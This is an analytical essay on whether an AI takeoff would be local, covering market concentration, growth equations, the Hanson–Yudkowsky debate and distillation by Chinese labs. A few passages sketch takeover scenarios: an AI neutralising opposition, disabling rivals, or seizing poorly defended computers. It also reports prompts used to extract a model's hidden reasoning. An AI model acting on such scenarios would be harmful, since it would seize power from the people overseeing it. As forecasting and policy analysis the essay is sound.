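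A hundredfold difference in one quarter could be the beginning of world A, but any young company with a hit product looks similar for a while. The measure is also misleading when total growth is small. If everyone else's output falls from 99 to 90 while the firm's rises from 1 to 20, the firm's share of growth is 190%. And if the firm buys a competitor, its output jumps although nobody has produced more.

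### The concentration index

Economists often summarise the shares in a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. With shares in percent, it runs from near zero for many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* uses the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, which gives 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, about 3.8 in this example. American agencies consider a market moderately concentrated from 1,000 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

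Suppose both example worlds begin with 100 equal firms, each with 1 unit of output. The index starts at 100 in both worlds and stays there in world B. In world A, if the other 99 firms remain equal to one another, it rises to about 7,230, the score of an economy with 1.4 equal firms.

But for most of the two years, the index in world A would be too low to worry anyone. It is 114 after six months and about 440 after a year, because squaring the shares makes small ones count for very little. It passes 1,800 only in the seventeenth month, about a month before the firm passes half of world output.

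A takeoff and a long-settled industry can have the same score at a given moment. About 23 equal firms that haven't grown in decades would also score around 440, and a stagnant monopoly scores 10,000. A rising share means that one actor is growing faster than the rest, and if total growth has also jumped far above its earlier rate, the pattern fits a local takeoff. Total growth matters because shares can rise without it. If the two smaller firms in the Justice Department's example merged, the index would go from 2,600 to 3,400 the same day. American regulators consider both the level of the index and its increase when they assess a merger, according to *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines.

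Several recent papers have applied the index to AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on chokepoints in the supply chain, squares only the shares of participants named in its sources. This in effect treats the remainder as many tiny firms, so its figures are lower bounds. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates an index for private AI investment in the top three countries but does not present the result as global. That caution is justified because the index for three participants can't be below 3,333, however evenly they divide the money.

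*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business ties between companies and uses several measures of concentration, which give different impressions. Among 740 companies in computing and hardware, the top tenth have 85.5% of the ties. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and close to 1 when one member has nearly everything, is 0.88. Yet the Herfindahl–Hirschman index is only 540 on the 10,000-point scale, well below the level American agencies would call moderately concentrated. The paper concludes that the supply chain is highly concentrated and becoming more so.

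Both results can be right. The Gini coefficient is high because hundreds of small companies have almost no ties, and the index is low because there are many large companies. Seventy-four companies that together hold most of an industry are an elite, but none of them is the single actor of a local takeoff. The index is more useful than the Gini coefficient for measuring locality, and the leader's own share is more useful than either. Counting ties also makes a company with three large contracts look smaller than one with thirty trivial ones.

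### How much is "most"?

Writers on takeoff use very different thresholds for calling one local. The lowest is that one actor grows faster than everyone else. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes Hanson as saying that the issue is the growth rate of one AI system relative to that of the rest of the world. This is a weak test on its own, because every successful start-up passes it.

A higher bar requires the actor to exceed everyone else combined. For quantities that can be summed, such as output or chips, this means holding over 50% of the total. Another commenter on Barnett's post used this threshold to describe an "individual takeoff", in which a single company or system accounts for most of humanity's economic output. Forethought also uses it when asking whether a company could outgrow the world. For countries, Forethought considers shares above 90% and above 99%.

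Capability is hard to add up across actors. A thousand mediocre mathematicians may never find a proof that one excellent mathematician finds in a week, so "more advanced AI than everyone else combined" has no obvious meaning. Hanson's version in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* is more precise because it requires a team and its AI to be more effective than the rest of the world "at least at one key task". A team could meet that condition while its output was still negligible.

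The firm in world A crosses these thresholds at very different times. The last two rows assume that its growth rate and everyone else's stay unchanged after the two years end.

| Threshold | When the firm crosses it | Its share of output then |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at a faster rate than everyone else | from the start | 1% |
| Adds more output than everyone else combined | month 7 | 6% |
| Produces more than everyone else combined | month 18 | 50% |
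| Produces over 90% of the total | month 26 | 90% |
| Produces over 99% of the total | month 35 | 99% |

Two forecasters watching the same firm could disagree for nearly a year and a half about whether a local takeoff had happened, only because one set the threshold at a 50% share and the other at 99%. A firm with a 50% share has as much as the rest of the world combined, while a firm with a 99% share has 99 times as much.

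### The dispute over output

The thresholds in the table are all based on output, which some writers think is the wrong quantity to watch. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that forecasters should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The abilities that bring it about may differ from those that raise world output, and they may take effect sooner. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is useless for replacing ordinary workers, but it might be well worth the price to a political faction. Power can also shift faster than an economy can build factories, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. If rival superpowers hoard their best systems, the technology for much faster growth could exist for some time without anyone selling it.

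Kokotajlo prefers to judge a takeoff by several conditions in the period before the point of no return, including whether AI progress is widely distributed or concentrated in a few projects. He illustrates the difference with two stories. In the first, a government requisitions its country's major computing centres for one leading company, which builds a human-level AI so large that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. The AI neutralises its opposition, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, and world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's definition, that is a slow takeoff. In the second, many different AIs exist and everyone is alarmed about them, but new products take years to reach the market. World growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

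In a 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected world output to stay on its trend until the world abruptly ends, partly because he thought regulation would keep AI out of most industries until an AI could get around it. If he is right, output figures would give no warning of even the most extreme local takeoff.

The best reply comes from Christiano, though it is recorded only in Kokotajlo's later review of his own post. Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better version arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

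A second reply concerns Kokotajlo's argument that European empires dominated the oceans by 1700, well before world output took off. In the EA Forum's discussion of the post, a commenter answered that Europe was already growing unusually fast by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, when the world's grew by 0.18%. On those figures, Britain had 0.9% of the world's people in 1500 and accounted for 2.5% of the world's population growth over the next two centuries. The commenter thought that data for individual countries were better than world totals. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and conceded that the history supported him less than he had thought. He also called the share prices of AI companies a significantly better measure than world output, though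 still not a great one.

That concession matters more for locality than the rest of the dispute does. World output is a poor measure because it adds everyone together, whereas the leader's own output at least shows whether one actor is pulling ahead. The question of delay remains open. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in three months, which fits Christiano's expectation that AI products would spread quickly. But world growth has so far stayed close to its historical average, as Kokotajlo would expect even if something important had already happened inside the laboratories.

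### A large lead and a small economy

Measuring a company's share of the world's cognitive labour can give a very different result from measuring its share of physical capital. In a scenario Forethought describes, the first company to automate AI research pulls ahead in algorithms and buys the vast majority of AI chips. It then controls close to 100% of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. But output also requires factories, machines and vehicles, and the world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. Even if the company acquired $1 trillion of it, an assumption Forethought considers generous, its share would be 0.25%.

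The local takeoff is nearly complete when measured by the company's share of cognitive labour, but it has hardly begun when measured by its share of physical capital, and the company's share of output may still be small. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* similarly expects that if AI soon improves itself through software alone, very superhuman AI would arrive before world growth reached, say, 25% a year. Forethought treats the company's next step as a race to build more physical capital than the rest of the world owns before another company automates AI research and reduces the first company's share of cognitive labour.

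## How a lead grows or shrinks

A company that owns 0.25% of the world's physical capital can still end up with most of it if its holdings grow faster than everyone else's for long enough. If the leader has x of some total, everyone else has y and the leader's share is s, then s/(1 − s) equals x/y, the ratio of the leader to the rest. A ratio grows at the difference between the growth rates of its two parts:

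growth rate of s/(1 − s) = leader's growth rate − everyone else's growth rate

A leader with 0.1% of the total has 1/999 as much as everyone else combined. To reach 50%, it must grow 999-fold relative to the rest, which takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A leader that starts with one millionth of the total needs about twenty. In 2008 Hanson thought that twenty doublings were nowhere near enough for a foom, but they would bring this leader to half the total if everyone else did not grow.

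The others usually grow too. If the leader doubles every six months and the rest double every year, the ratio between them doubles once a year, and ten doublings of that ratio take ten years. If the leader doubles every month and the rest every two months, ten doublings take only 20 months. The leader grows twice as fast as the rest in both examples, so a general speed-up makes shares change sooner even if relative growth rates stay the same.

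### Equal exponential growth

If everyone grows at the same rate, shares stay fixed, even though the absolute gap widens. This requires either that each actor gets the same return on reinvesting its own output, whatever its size, or that all of them draw on a common stock of knowledge. In Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a saver with $100,000 in bonds at 5% reinvests 80% of the interest, so the savings grow by 4% a year. A second saver who started with $10,000 and did the same would always have a tenth as much. If the second saver reinvested only 40%, those savings would grow by 2% a year, and the ratio between the two would double in about 35 years.

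A lead can also shrink without any copying. In Ord's equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, an exponent r below 1 means that an actor's percentage growth rate falls as it gets bigger. With r = ½, the square root of capability rises by the same amount for everyone. Actors at 100 and 25 have square roots of 10 and 5. After both roots rise by 10, the actors are at 400 and 225, and the leader's share has dropped from 80% to 64%. After a total rise of 90, it is 53%.

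### A fixed lead time

Now suppose a follower retraces the leader's path after a delay of L. If the doubling time is D, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). The table shows the leader's advantage over one follower, and then over ten, when each is six months behind.

| Doubling time | Leader's capability ÷ a follower's | Leader's share against one follower | Leader's share against ten |
|---|---|---|---|
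| 24 months | 1.19 | 54% | 11% |
| 12 months | 1.41 | 59% | 12% |
| 6 months | 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 1 month | 64 | 98% | 86% |

The follower in this case gets the same inputs as the leader, only later. It might start the same research programme six months after the leader, or learn from the leader's products and publications six months after they appear. Whether the gap changes depends on whether the delay shrinks along with the doubling time. If AI speeds up copying and research by the same factor, the ratio of delay to doubling time (L/D) stays the same, and so does the gap.

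Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008) describes an extreme case in which a state produces the first working emulations of human researchers one day before its rivals, on computers that run them at 10,000 times human speed. An hour's lead would give the emulations more than a year to think, and they might use it to make themselves ten times faster still. But if computers were so slow that the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead would give them about 15 minutes of thought, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would be no special advantage.

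The size of a gap also depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the underlying measure. If a chess program gains 200 points a year and its rival stays a year behind, the program is always 200 points ahead and the odds in its favour stay at about three to one, but the ratio of the two ratings approaches 1. The lead time is a year on either scale, which is a reason to report it alongside any gap in capability.

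### Hyperbolic growth

In hyperbolic growth, an actor's growth rate is proportional to its size. Forethought uses the formula

Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units, the follower with 40, and k is 1/600 a year for each unit of output.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's current growth rate | Follower's current growth rate | Leader's share |
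|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 10% | 7% | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 1,000% | 20% | 98% |

The follower has nearly tripled its output in under ten years, and its growth has sped up throughout, but it has stayed exactly five years behind the leader. With these numbers the leader's output is 600/(10 − t) and the follower's is 600/(15 − t), the same curve five years later. This growth is hyperbolic, so the doubling time shrinks while the lead time stays fixed. The leader's next doubling takes five years at the start, six months at year 9 and about 18 days at year 9.9.

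The formula would make the leader's output infinite in year 10, but the leader would pull away on any superexponential curve, including those Ord describes that never reach a vertical asymptote. Each doubling on such a curve takes less time than the last, so a fixed lead in time covers more doublings as growth continues.

Ord gives two reasons why the widening should stop. The first is that each round of a feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. It can be seconds for the software wrapped around an AI model, months for a better way of training one, or decades for a new way of making chips. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, and each round improves the AI by a constant proportion, superexponential growth becomes a fast but ordinary exponential. The second reason is that capability later approaches a ceiling and growth slows.

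Suppose that a follower stays six months behind while the doubling time falls from a year to a month. The leader's capability grows from 1.4 times the follower's to 64 times, and the ratio then holds steady until capability nears its ceiling, when it shrinks again. If capability follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the leader is about 33 times as capable as the follower when it is halfway to the ceiling, and about twice as capable six months later. Rasmus Faber made a similar point in a comment on *Total Nano Domination*: if intelligence has an upper limit, a 30-minute head start just means reaching it 30 minutes earlier. Another commenter replied that a sufficiently capable AI could use the 30 minutes to disable its rivals, in which case they would never reach the limit.

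### What trade and copying do to the curve

The larger actor extends its lead under hyperbolic growth because each actor's growth rate depends only on its own output. Forethought notes that this assumption would make sense for units that produce all their own inputs. If the two actors in the table instead trade and share technology freely, both grow at a rate proportional to their combined output, which starts at 100, and their shares stay at 60% and 40%. The leader also grows faster than it would alone, reaching 120 units after three years instead of five, so cutting itself off to protect its lead would slow its growth.

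A leader can fall behind if the other actors trade with one another. Suppose one actor starts with 40 units and three others start with 20 each. If none of them trade, the largest has 54% of the total after nine years. If the three smaller actors form a trading bloc, the bloc grows like a single actor with 60 units, and the original leader has 14% after the same period. Forethought makes this argument about countries and concludes that a leader would need more than half of the total to outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries trade with one another.

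Sharing is usually partial. Suppose half of each actor's output also helps the other to grow, perhaps because half of all discoveries leak. By the time the leader in the table has 6,000 units, its share is about 81% instead of 98%. Leaks on that scale slow the divergence but don't stop it. But copying a technology is often much easier than discovering it, which helped Japan and China to grow faster than the United States for long stretches of the last century. If copying is easy enough, the follower grows faster than the leader and the ratio between them falls.

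Self-sufficiency is also a matter of degree. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky pointed out that someone like Engelbart, however good his software, still had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and couldn't improve either. His gains could compound only through the things he made himself. A molecular factory that could build solar cells and copies of itself would need much less from outside. Yet machines might first make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, 90% and 99%, and if twenty-five countries were racing, none would suddenly become the only one with self-replication. Yudkowsky accepted that such a race could stay close, and that a group that gets most of its research from outside wouldn't gain much from a local advantage of 50%. He worried that races would become less stable as each competitor took over more of its own supply chain.

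### Smooth, steep and full of cliffs

In November 2008 Hanson warned that any technology can set off a winner-take-all race if enough people expect one, because each side then refuses to share. Yudkowsky replied, in a comment that he and Hanson later reprinted, that this is true of only one of three possible technology landscapes. In a smooth landscape, nobody takes everything even if nobody shares. In a somewhat steep one, a participant who doesn't share can pull ahead and dominate, but if everyone shares, the leader controls only a small fraction of the progress. In a landscape with upward cliffs, or where progress is naturally hard to share, participants can trade everything they know and one of them can still make a further discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably somewhat steep and that AI had cliffs.

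| Landscape | Closest growth case | If nobody shares | If everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Equal exponential growth, or a short lead with slow doublings | Shares barely move | Shares barely move |
| Somewhat steep | Hyperbolic growth | The largest actor pulls away | Shares stay fixed |
| With cliffs | A sudden jump by one actor | Whoever jumps pulls away | Whoever jumps may still pull away |

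The growth equations don't match Yudkowsky's account perfectly. He wrote that one participant in a somewhat steep landscape would pull ahead through compound interest, but that happens only if interest rates differ or rise with size. The smooth growth equations also contain no cliffs. In the share equation, a cliff is a jump in x. A discovery that doubles the leader's capability overnight counts as one doubling, like any other. To reach half the field, an actor with 1% would need a discovery that multiplied its capability by 99, or several smaller discoveries before anyone copied the first.

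Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) suggests that a slowly improving AI might speed up suddenly by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet, or by earning enough to rent a great many computers. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make some AIs improve only ten times as fast. Even so, if everyone else doubles once a year and one actor starts to double ten times a year, it gains nine doublings on them, enough to go from 0.1% of the total to about a third in a single year.

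He also described a participant that leaves the trading arrangement but keeps watching public progress and adds private advances. At ordinary speeds, such a participant pulls ahead slowly, according to the share equation. If its private advances add 10 percentage points a year to its growth rate, ten doublings relative to the rest take nearly 70 years. If everything ran a hundred times faster, the ten doublings would take about eight months.

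Hanson answered that the landscape argument might be made to work, but that he hadn't seen anyone do it. He thought anyone claiming AI was far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needed a very good argument.

### The dispute over growth mathematics

Hanson also doubted that the curve would be steep. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" (4 December 2008), he compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to the sales forecasts of dot-com start-ups, which stayed flat for a while and then shot up. He imagined a company that examines many models of demand and finds that nearly all give either very slow or explosive growth. Because explosive growth would return billions, the company calls itself a great investment even if the chance of such growth is only 0.1%. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, and few nations or species have ever grown a thousandfold.

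The same objection applies to extrapolating from AI companies now. Anthropic's annualised revenue in spring 2026 was just under 0.03% of world output, so it would have to grow more than 3,000-fold relative to the rest of the world's output to reach half of the total. Its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of that year, and at that pace it would reach half in about 20 months. Hanson's argument gives a good reason to expect growth to slow, but not to expect it by a particular date.

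More fundamentally, Hanson argued that economies are full of feedback loops, which have usually added up to steady exponential growth. A larger population produces more inventors. Cheaper transport lets factories serve bigger markets and specialise, which can improve transport again. Standard growth theory contains many such loops, and Hanson insisted that they don't have to make growth accelerate.

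Yudkowsky replied that he meant something stronger than one improvement helping another. Suppose technology follows some curve y = F(t) while the researchers' minds stay the same. If the technology they produce then does the research itself, the curve changes to dy/dt = F(y). This is like going from owning a single bond to reinvesting all the interest. But Yudkowsky said that most AIs would never take off, and that if the returns are poor enough, the new curve is slower than the old one.

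*Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes testing how strong a feedback loop is by imagining Intel's engineers with computers from ten years earlier or later and estimating how much their progress would change. Yudkowsky guessed that the next doubling in computing power would take 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18, so the loop from computers to chip design was weak. If the engineers were themselves emulations running on the chips, chips six doublings better would make them work 64 times as fast. A commenter objected that engineers couldn't simulate modern chip designs on computers from 1998, but Yudkowsky expected them to use many old computers together. The same test would be informative at an AI company today, because the fraction of code that AI writes doesn't show how much research would slow down if the staff had only last year's models.

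Hanson thought Yudkowsky's equation left out most of what even basic growth models include. He could see what separated a strong loop from a weak one in a very simple model, but not in a realistic one. Yudkowsky argued that many sources of diminishing returns in human economies, such as bad incentives, taxes and unwieldy organisations, wouldn't carry over to a single mind. Hanson answered that people in any field pursue the easiest gains first, which is a much more basic reason for returns to diminish.

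Yudkowsky claimed that a closed loop of self-improvement should either peter out or go foom. In *Hard Takeoff* he called a gradual takeoff a "keyhole" because it would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. One commenter called this a false dichotomy because the growth rate m in the compound interest equation, dy/dt = my, can take any value.

Ord's mathematics supports the commenter. Growth can be far from flat without exploding. If r = ½, for example, capability grows as the square of time. Growth in that equation is exponential only if r is exactly 1, but a minimum generation time can produce exponential growth without that condition. Yudkowsky accepted that progress might look exponential over short periods, and he didn't believe that mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff in numbers. When a reader asked how he could then rule out a gradual takeoff, he said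 that he was estimating the size of a target, not predicting a path. He thought that an AI's progress would almost certainly be either much slower or much faster than human timescales. That claim doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. As Ord points out, if self-improvement only made the old curve run ten times as fast, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

This argument couldn't have settled whether takeoff would be local, no matter who won. A project with a shorter doubling time can outgrow the rest even if Hanson is right about exponentials. And if everyone gets the faster computers, shares don't change even if Yudkowsky is right about the loop.

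## What keeps improvements inside one project and what spreads them

A project that finds a better way to build AI stays ahead only until its rivals have the method too. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought AI improvements would be hard to pass on, even between projects that wanted to share them. Hanson expected them to spread much as improvements do in other industries.

### Why improvements might stay put

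Yudkowsky set out his reasons in the December 2008 post on locality that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He began with the AI research of the time, when nobody could buy a database of what other AIs had learned and plug it into a new AI. A programmer could get records of old chess games, but a new chess program still had to learn from them itself.

Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it hard to share what they learn because of the way a mind stores knowledge. If two AIs running the same code each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. From then on, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. They could work out a common vocabulary by pointing to things both have seen, but they would still need a special language designed for sharing knowledge. Sharing is much harder if the AIs also have different architectures,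 or basic designs. Yudkowsky expected it to get harder before it got easier as AIs grew more sophisticated. Cheaper computing would also make sharing less necessary, because each AI could learn from the raw data on its own.

Yudkowsky thought the same barrier would apply to changes in an AI's code, because an AI could alter its own code much more easily than it could sell the alteration to an AI written differently. Abstract insights might spread more easily, but he noted that only a few algorithms had ever come into general use. An AI that could understand someone else's algorithm and fit it into its own design would already be able to do AI research, and he expected a takeoff to have started somewhere by then. He therefore expected improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, to stay with the AI that made them. He allowed an exception for AIs with a common code base that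 programmers had deliberately built to share, and he doubted that translation problems would delay a superintelligence for long.

This is a good argument about AIs that trade directly with one another, but rival projects can also learn from each other through people. A researcher can read a paper, or hire someone who worked on the system it describes, and then rebuild the idea in a different code base.

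### Standards and content

Hanson replied three days later, in "Shared AI Wins", that the variety of designs was a sign of a young technology. He argued that almost every technology starts out in many styles, such as steam-powered cars or mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settles on one that later seems obvious. After that, competitors work on small variations, and those who keep to an odd standard become marginal. He thought academic researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about writing papers than building real systems, and that commercial developers tried much harder to make their systems compatible.

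Hanson also thought that most of an AI's value would lie in its content, meaning its many small, modular features, rather than in its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular ones. Modules are fairly easy to copy between systems with the same architecture, so if AIs improve mainly by adding content, a community with common standards will outdo any project working alone. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. When Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data, Hanson answered that babies also inherit a great deal of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults direct their attention and tell them lots of things. He thought an AI would also have to inherit large parts of what humanity has learned.

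If architecture matters more than Hanson believed, a project could still get ahead through a series of private insights. Hanson's twenty doublings, each from one insight, would put it ahead by a factor of a million only if rivals learned none of the insights. If rivals learn each insight by the time the leader has found two more, the leader is never more than four times as effective as they are.

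### What makes competitors unequal

Two weeks before this exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky had largely agreed on what determines the gap between competitors. The table gives the main items from Hanson's list of fifteen factors and from Yudkowsky's additions.

| Factor | Whose | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lumpy design | Hanson | Widens it if quality depends on a few crucial choices |
| Cumulative advantage | Hanson | Widens it if earlier wins help a firm to win again |
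| Grab it first | Hanson | Widens it if a resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth |
| Information leaks | Hanson | Narrow it, because others copy the best |
| Shared standards | Hanson | Narrow it, because competitors can understand and use what leaks |
| Interdependence | Hanson | Narrows it, because a winner's gains also go to its suppliers |
| Structure variance | Yudkowsky | Widens it if competitors have very different designs |
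| Recursivity | Yudkowsky | Widens it if a competitor's output quickly becomes its own input |
| Smooth payoffs | Yudkowsky | Narrow it, because competitors who aren't racing for a single grand prize share more |

Lumpy design matters because luck tends to cancel out across many small choices, but less so across a few large ones. Suppose a firm has an even chance of getting each design choice right. If quality depends on 100 choices worth one point each, firms will typically score within about 5 points of 50. If it depends on four choices worth 25 points each, the typical deviation is 25 points, and one firm in sixteen gets everything right.

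Hanson also expected that with more competitors, the best firm would beat the second best by less but the average firm by more. If each firm's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best of three firms scores 75 on average and the second best 50. With nine firms, the scores are 90 and 80. The lead over second place shrinks from 25 points to 10, while the lead over the average firm grows from 25 to 40. But in this example no firm can score above 100. If a rare insight can make a product hundreds of times better, every new competitor adds another chance of an extreme result, and the gap between the top two can grow.

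Yudkowsky gave the most weight to recursivity and cumulative advantage. Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to the list, but he wasn't sure what "recursivity" meant and didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams that build tools.

### One architecture for nearly everyone

Hanson was right about standards. Most leading AI models are now transformers, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design, so one company's method became the basis of a rival's main product.

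*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scored the two men's predictions in 2023, calls Hanson the clear winner on whether learned content is easy to exchange. Developers routinely take a network trained to recognise images or represent text and reuse it for other tasks. They have joined an image model to a language model using only a simple linear mapping. They can even merge certain networks by averaging their weights, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. The essay also agrees with Hanson that one project's improvements help another, because a better transformer would help with speech, text and images.

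Yudkowsky does better on other points. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to hand-code common-sense knowledge as logical statements, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Cyc had about 25 million such statements by 2023, but the leading AI systems did not use them. The essay also gives Yudkowsky a little credit for expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations. It weighs the importance of computing power heavily in Hanson's favor and concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall on a small sample of predictions.

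Several readers thought the verdict on sharing was backwards. One said that transferring learned knowledge between two language models is nearly impossible, and that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one. Another replied that averaging the weights of language models works if the models start from the same weights and share the early part of their training. The first reader thought this condition ruled out most pairs of models. Another objection was that the "source code" in Yudkowsky's argument corresponds to a network's weights, since the weights encode whatever the network has learned about how to think. A change to one network's weights is nearly useless in another network, so an improvement in one model's reasoning would not carry over to another model.

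These critics have a point about direct exchange between models, and the need for a common starting point looks much like Yudkowsky's exception for AIs with a common code base. But a takeoff is local only if rival projects fail to get the improvement by any route, and until 2023 they usually got it. Yudkowsky's apple example also looks different now, because two language models may store the concept in ways the other couldn't read, yet both can describe an apple in English, a language designed for sharing knowledge.

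The essay leaves the dispute over architecture and content undecided. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and GPT-4 learned from a large part of everything people have written. Hanson had said AI would need roughly this kind of inherited human knowledge, although GPT-4's architecture is much simpler and more general than his enthusiasm for Cyc would suggest.

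Whether improvements stay inside one project depends more on where a model's content comes from than on how much content the model needs. Any project can collect public text, but data from a model's own practice belong to the project that ran it. A company whose models learn mainly by trial and error could therefore build up content that nobody else has.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Rivals can still get such content through distillation. Developers train a weaker "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers or task demonstrations. They don't need the teacher's code or weights, and the two models can have different architectures.

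*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how this works. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers short of computing power because they can use one expensive query over and over.

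Each student model still does its own learning from data, much as Yudkowsky predicted. He expected this to keep improvements local, but the data now include the leader's answers, and training on them passes on much of the improvement.

According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The researchers in Shanghai warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A follower that used only distillation might stay a steady distance behind the leader but would have trouble overtaking it.

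Models also spread when developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites figures showing that the share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Sequoia also reports that some Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers for their own models. Adaptations of the same Qwen model start from the same weights, so their developers have a good chance of merging them successfully.

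### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, MeriTalk reported. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build AI.

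In the advisory, the agencies accuse DeepSeek of organised campaigns to copy four families of American models since late 2024, and Moonshot of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025. Z.AI allegedly extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies say the companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can reveal reasoning the provider meant to hide. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost excludes the cost of data obtained this way.

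The agencies' only claim about the Chinese state's role was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment from Bloomberg, The Next Web's source, or from others. An American official told Reuters that Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

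The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources have an obvious interest in their answers. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs.

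If Chinese companies are catching up mainly through distillation, an American company could widen its lead by cutting off access to its models. If their own engineering matters more, they would keep most of their speed without that access. DW reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, and in some tests matched or beat it with far less computing power. That suggests engineering skill, but a distilled model can also need less computing power than the model it learned from, because the original has already done the computationally heavy work.

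### What the laboratories keep to themselves

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, thinks the advantage of distilled abilities may fade as companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation. Just Security argues that the companies' technical defences haven't been enough to change the incentives and won't deter Chinese laboratories. The September advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would then get worse answers and have no way to know.

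Companies also publish less than they used to. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it disclosed the model's size and the make-up of its training data. It disclosed neither for GPT-4 in 2023. The AI researcher François Chollet has blamed OpenAI for a complete end to publication of frontier research. The decline in publishing fits what Yudkowsky wrote about smooth payoffs, since companies that expect to gain a great deal from being first have less reason to share.

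Employees still take ideas with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, for example. Departing employees can usually take a method but not a model, because copying a company's code or weights is theft. In 2024, according to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

The most effective way for a company to protect a model from distillation is not to release it, and the leading laboratories do have stronger models than the ones they sell. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before selling it, and a rival then takes three months to distil it, which leaves the rival nine months behind. The company's best model is then about 1.7 times as capable as the rival's if capability doubles every year, and 512 times as capable if it doubles every month.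 The company can also use the unreleased model during those six months to help build its successor.

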